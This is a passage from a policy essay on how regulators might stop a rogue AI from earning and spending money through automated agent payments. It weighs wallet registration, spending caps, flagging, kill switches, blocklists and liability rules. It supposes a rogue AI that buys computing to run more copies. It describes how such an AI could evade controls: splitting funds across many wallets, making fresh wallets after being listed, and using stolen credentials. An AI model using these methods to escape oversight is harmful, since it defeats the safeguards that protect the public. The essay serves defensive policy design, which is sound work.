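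Each mistake might do little harm. At the x402 average of 26 cents, the blocked lawful payments would total about $52,000, but the blocked rogue payments would total only $468. Reviewing each block for five minutes would take about 16,800 hours, or more than nine hours for every rogue payment found.

Looking for rogue wallets instead of rogue payments would help. About 490,000 wallets made x402 payments on Base in the period Ling and colleagues studied. If 20 of them were rogue and the filter was equally accurate, it would flag 18 rogue wallets and about 490 lawful ones. Around 96% of the flags would still be wrong, but a small team could investigate them all. Each mistake would be more serious, however, because freezing a company's wallet would stop everything its agents were buying.

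Ransom rules largely avoid this problem because the victim already knows which payment is the ransom.

### Denton's tools and the official proposals

Denton lists five types of control: registering the wallets that agents use, managing their access to software, limiting what or how much they can buy, flagging unusual payments, and preparing powers to cut agents off in an emergency.

A rogue AI would have no reason to register its wallet. Registration would restrict the AI only if sellers refused every unregistered wallet, including those of people who use no AI.

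Registering agents one by one could also be impractical. GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of identity codes for companies, expects many agents to work in groups, on small tasks and for a short time (*Agentic AI in Payments*, 2026), so the companies responsible for them would have to issue and cancel credentials often. It suggests credentials that link each agent to a company with a GLEIF code and state what the agent may do. GLEIF has an interest in wider use of its codes, but it makes sense to register each company once and let it vouch for its agents.

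Controls on software access would apply to APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another's services. A bank or cloud company could give each agent its own access key, limit what the key allowed and cancel it if something went wrong. This works well where customers have accounts, but badly with x402, which lets an agent buy from a seller without opening an account.

Spending caps would mainly protect owners from their own agents' mistakes. An agent that earned $1,000 a day could get around a daily cap of $50 per wallet by splitting the money among 20 wallets, which cost almost nothing to create. Limits on what agents may buy look more promising. If unidentified agents could buy weather data but not computing, harmless agents could keep working while a rogue AI lost a legal way to run more copies. Cloud companies would have to enforce the limit, though, because a blockchain transfer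 does not show what the money bought.

Flagging would produce the false alarms described above. There is also no obvious moment to act on a flag, since no human reviews the payment before it goes through. Payment firms would have to delay payments to create one, which would defeat much of the purpose of making them automatic.

Emergency powers would affect fewer people, provided governments seldom used them. A government with evidence of a rogue AI could order facilitators to place a 24-hour hold on payments from wallets without credentials. A complete halt on Base in the first half of 2026 would have interrupted an average of about 145,500 payments a day, most of them probably worth a few cents. The disruption would be much worse if hospitals or power companies came to depend on such payments. Denton suggests that central banks could hold these powers for cases that threaten financial stability,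 while consumer regulators might run the wallet register.

Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a single kill switch could fail, and that a hacker who gained control of it could stop lawful payments. They recommend spreading control among several institutions, responding in stages and limiting each stoppage to the affected part of the system. This advice is sensible, but it would slow the response to an AI that could move its money within seconds.

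Their note offers analysis and does not set IMF policy. Its main design idea is that an AI agent proposes a payment and a separate system with fixed rules decides whether it goes ahead. This would restrain an agent whose owner had installed such a system, but it would restrain a rogue AI that controlled its own wallet only if the payee or an intermediary also applied the rules.

Other official work in 2026 has similar limits. Davidovic and Tourpe describe Singapore's framework for AI agents, which gives organisations guidance on restricting agents' powers and choosing when a person must approve an action. According to PYMNTS, American regulators are planning identity checks for stablecoins that could also apply when someone exchanges coins for dollars directly with the issuer. A rogue AI that spent its coins on servers would not face that check, though the server company might if it exchanged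 the coins with the issuer.

### A known wallet or a whole class of payee

A government could avoid most of the uncertainty by banning payments to particular wallets. Once it had linked a wallet to a rogue AI, it could publish the address, and payment software could automatically block payments to it. Honest customers would not have to judge whether a seller was an AI, and officials would need evidence only about that wallet. A stablecoin issuer such as Circle can also freeze its coins at a given address.

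But the AI could create a new wallet as soon as it saw its address on the list, as ransomware gangs already do. A rule against paying any unidentified agent would cover the new wallet from the start, but everyone would then have to decide which wallets belonged to such agents.

One compromise would be to block the listed wallet and every wallet that had received money from the same source, but this could block too many wallets. Ling and colleagues found that a single source had provided the first funds for 57% of the 227,133 Solana wallets that made x402 payments, or about 128,500 wallets. If these wallets belonged to customers of one platform, the rule could cut off all of them because of one customer's rogue agent.

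A rule that applied only after a confirmed attack would be safer. The authorities could name the wallets involved, trace the money leaving them and order a short hold on wallets that received large amounts of it. People with no connection to the attack would rarely notice. But the authorities could act only after discovering the rogue AI, so the rule could limit an attack but could not stop the AI from earning money beforehand.

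### What a deceived payer should have known

Suppose a small company pays $5 for a translation, and the seller is a rogue AI that presents a stolen but valid credential in the name of a real business. Strict liability would punish the company anyway, which seems unfair and would give it less reason to check credentials next time.

A rule that punished only those who knew would spare the company, but it would also spare a server firm that deliberately avoided asking. Lawmakers could adapt a middle standard from Australia, where a firm's ransom report must cover what it "knows or is able, by reasonable search or enquiry, to find out", according to Mondaq's *New mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion reporting*.

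What counts as reasonable should depend on the payer and the amount. Someone spending $5 should be liable only for knowingly paying an unidentified agent. A company renting out $5,000 of computing can afford to check a credential, and should be liable if it skips the check or ignores an obvious warning. A facilitator can spread the cost of one check over thousands of payments, so it should have the strictest duty. But it should not owe a penalty if it does the required checks and someone deceives it with a stolen identity.

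A rule could require a deceived company to stop paying the wallet and report what it knows once the authorities or the credential's real owner warn it. A company that reports promptly should face no penalty for its earlier payments, since the authorities need its messages and records to trace the AI.

The standard is harder to apply when the payer is an agent. Australia's reporting duty covers a firm that is "aware" that someone else has paid a ransom on its behalf, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Cyber Security (Ransomware Payment Reporting) Rules 2025* (2025). Suppose a company's purchasing agent reads a message revealing that a seller has no principal, logs it and pays anyway, and no employee sees the message. If liability depended only on what employees knew, companies could avoid it by never reading their agents' logs. A fairer test would be whether the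 company had set up its agent to make the required checks and stop when one failed.

Experts disagree about how much new law this would take. Davidovic and Tourpe say existing rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorised payments from a user's negligence when an agent sends money to the wrong place. GLEIF thinks existing law can allocate responsibility, and that companies mainly lack reliable evidence of what they authorised their agents to do. GLEIF's view is plausible for the purchasing agent, because a court can question its owner. It helps less with the translation seller, because the business named in the credential is another victim and there may be no one else to hold responsible.
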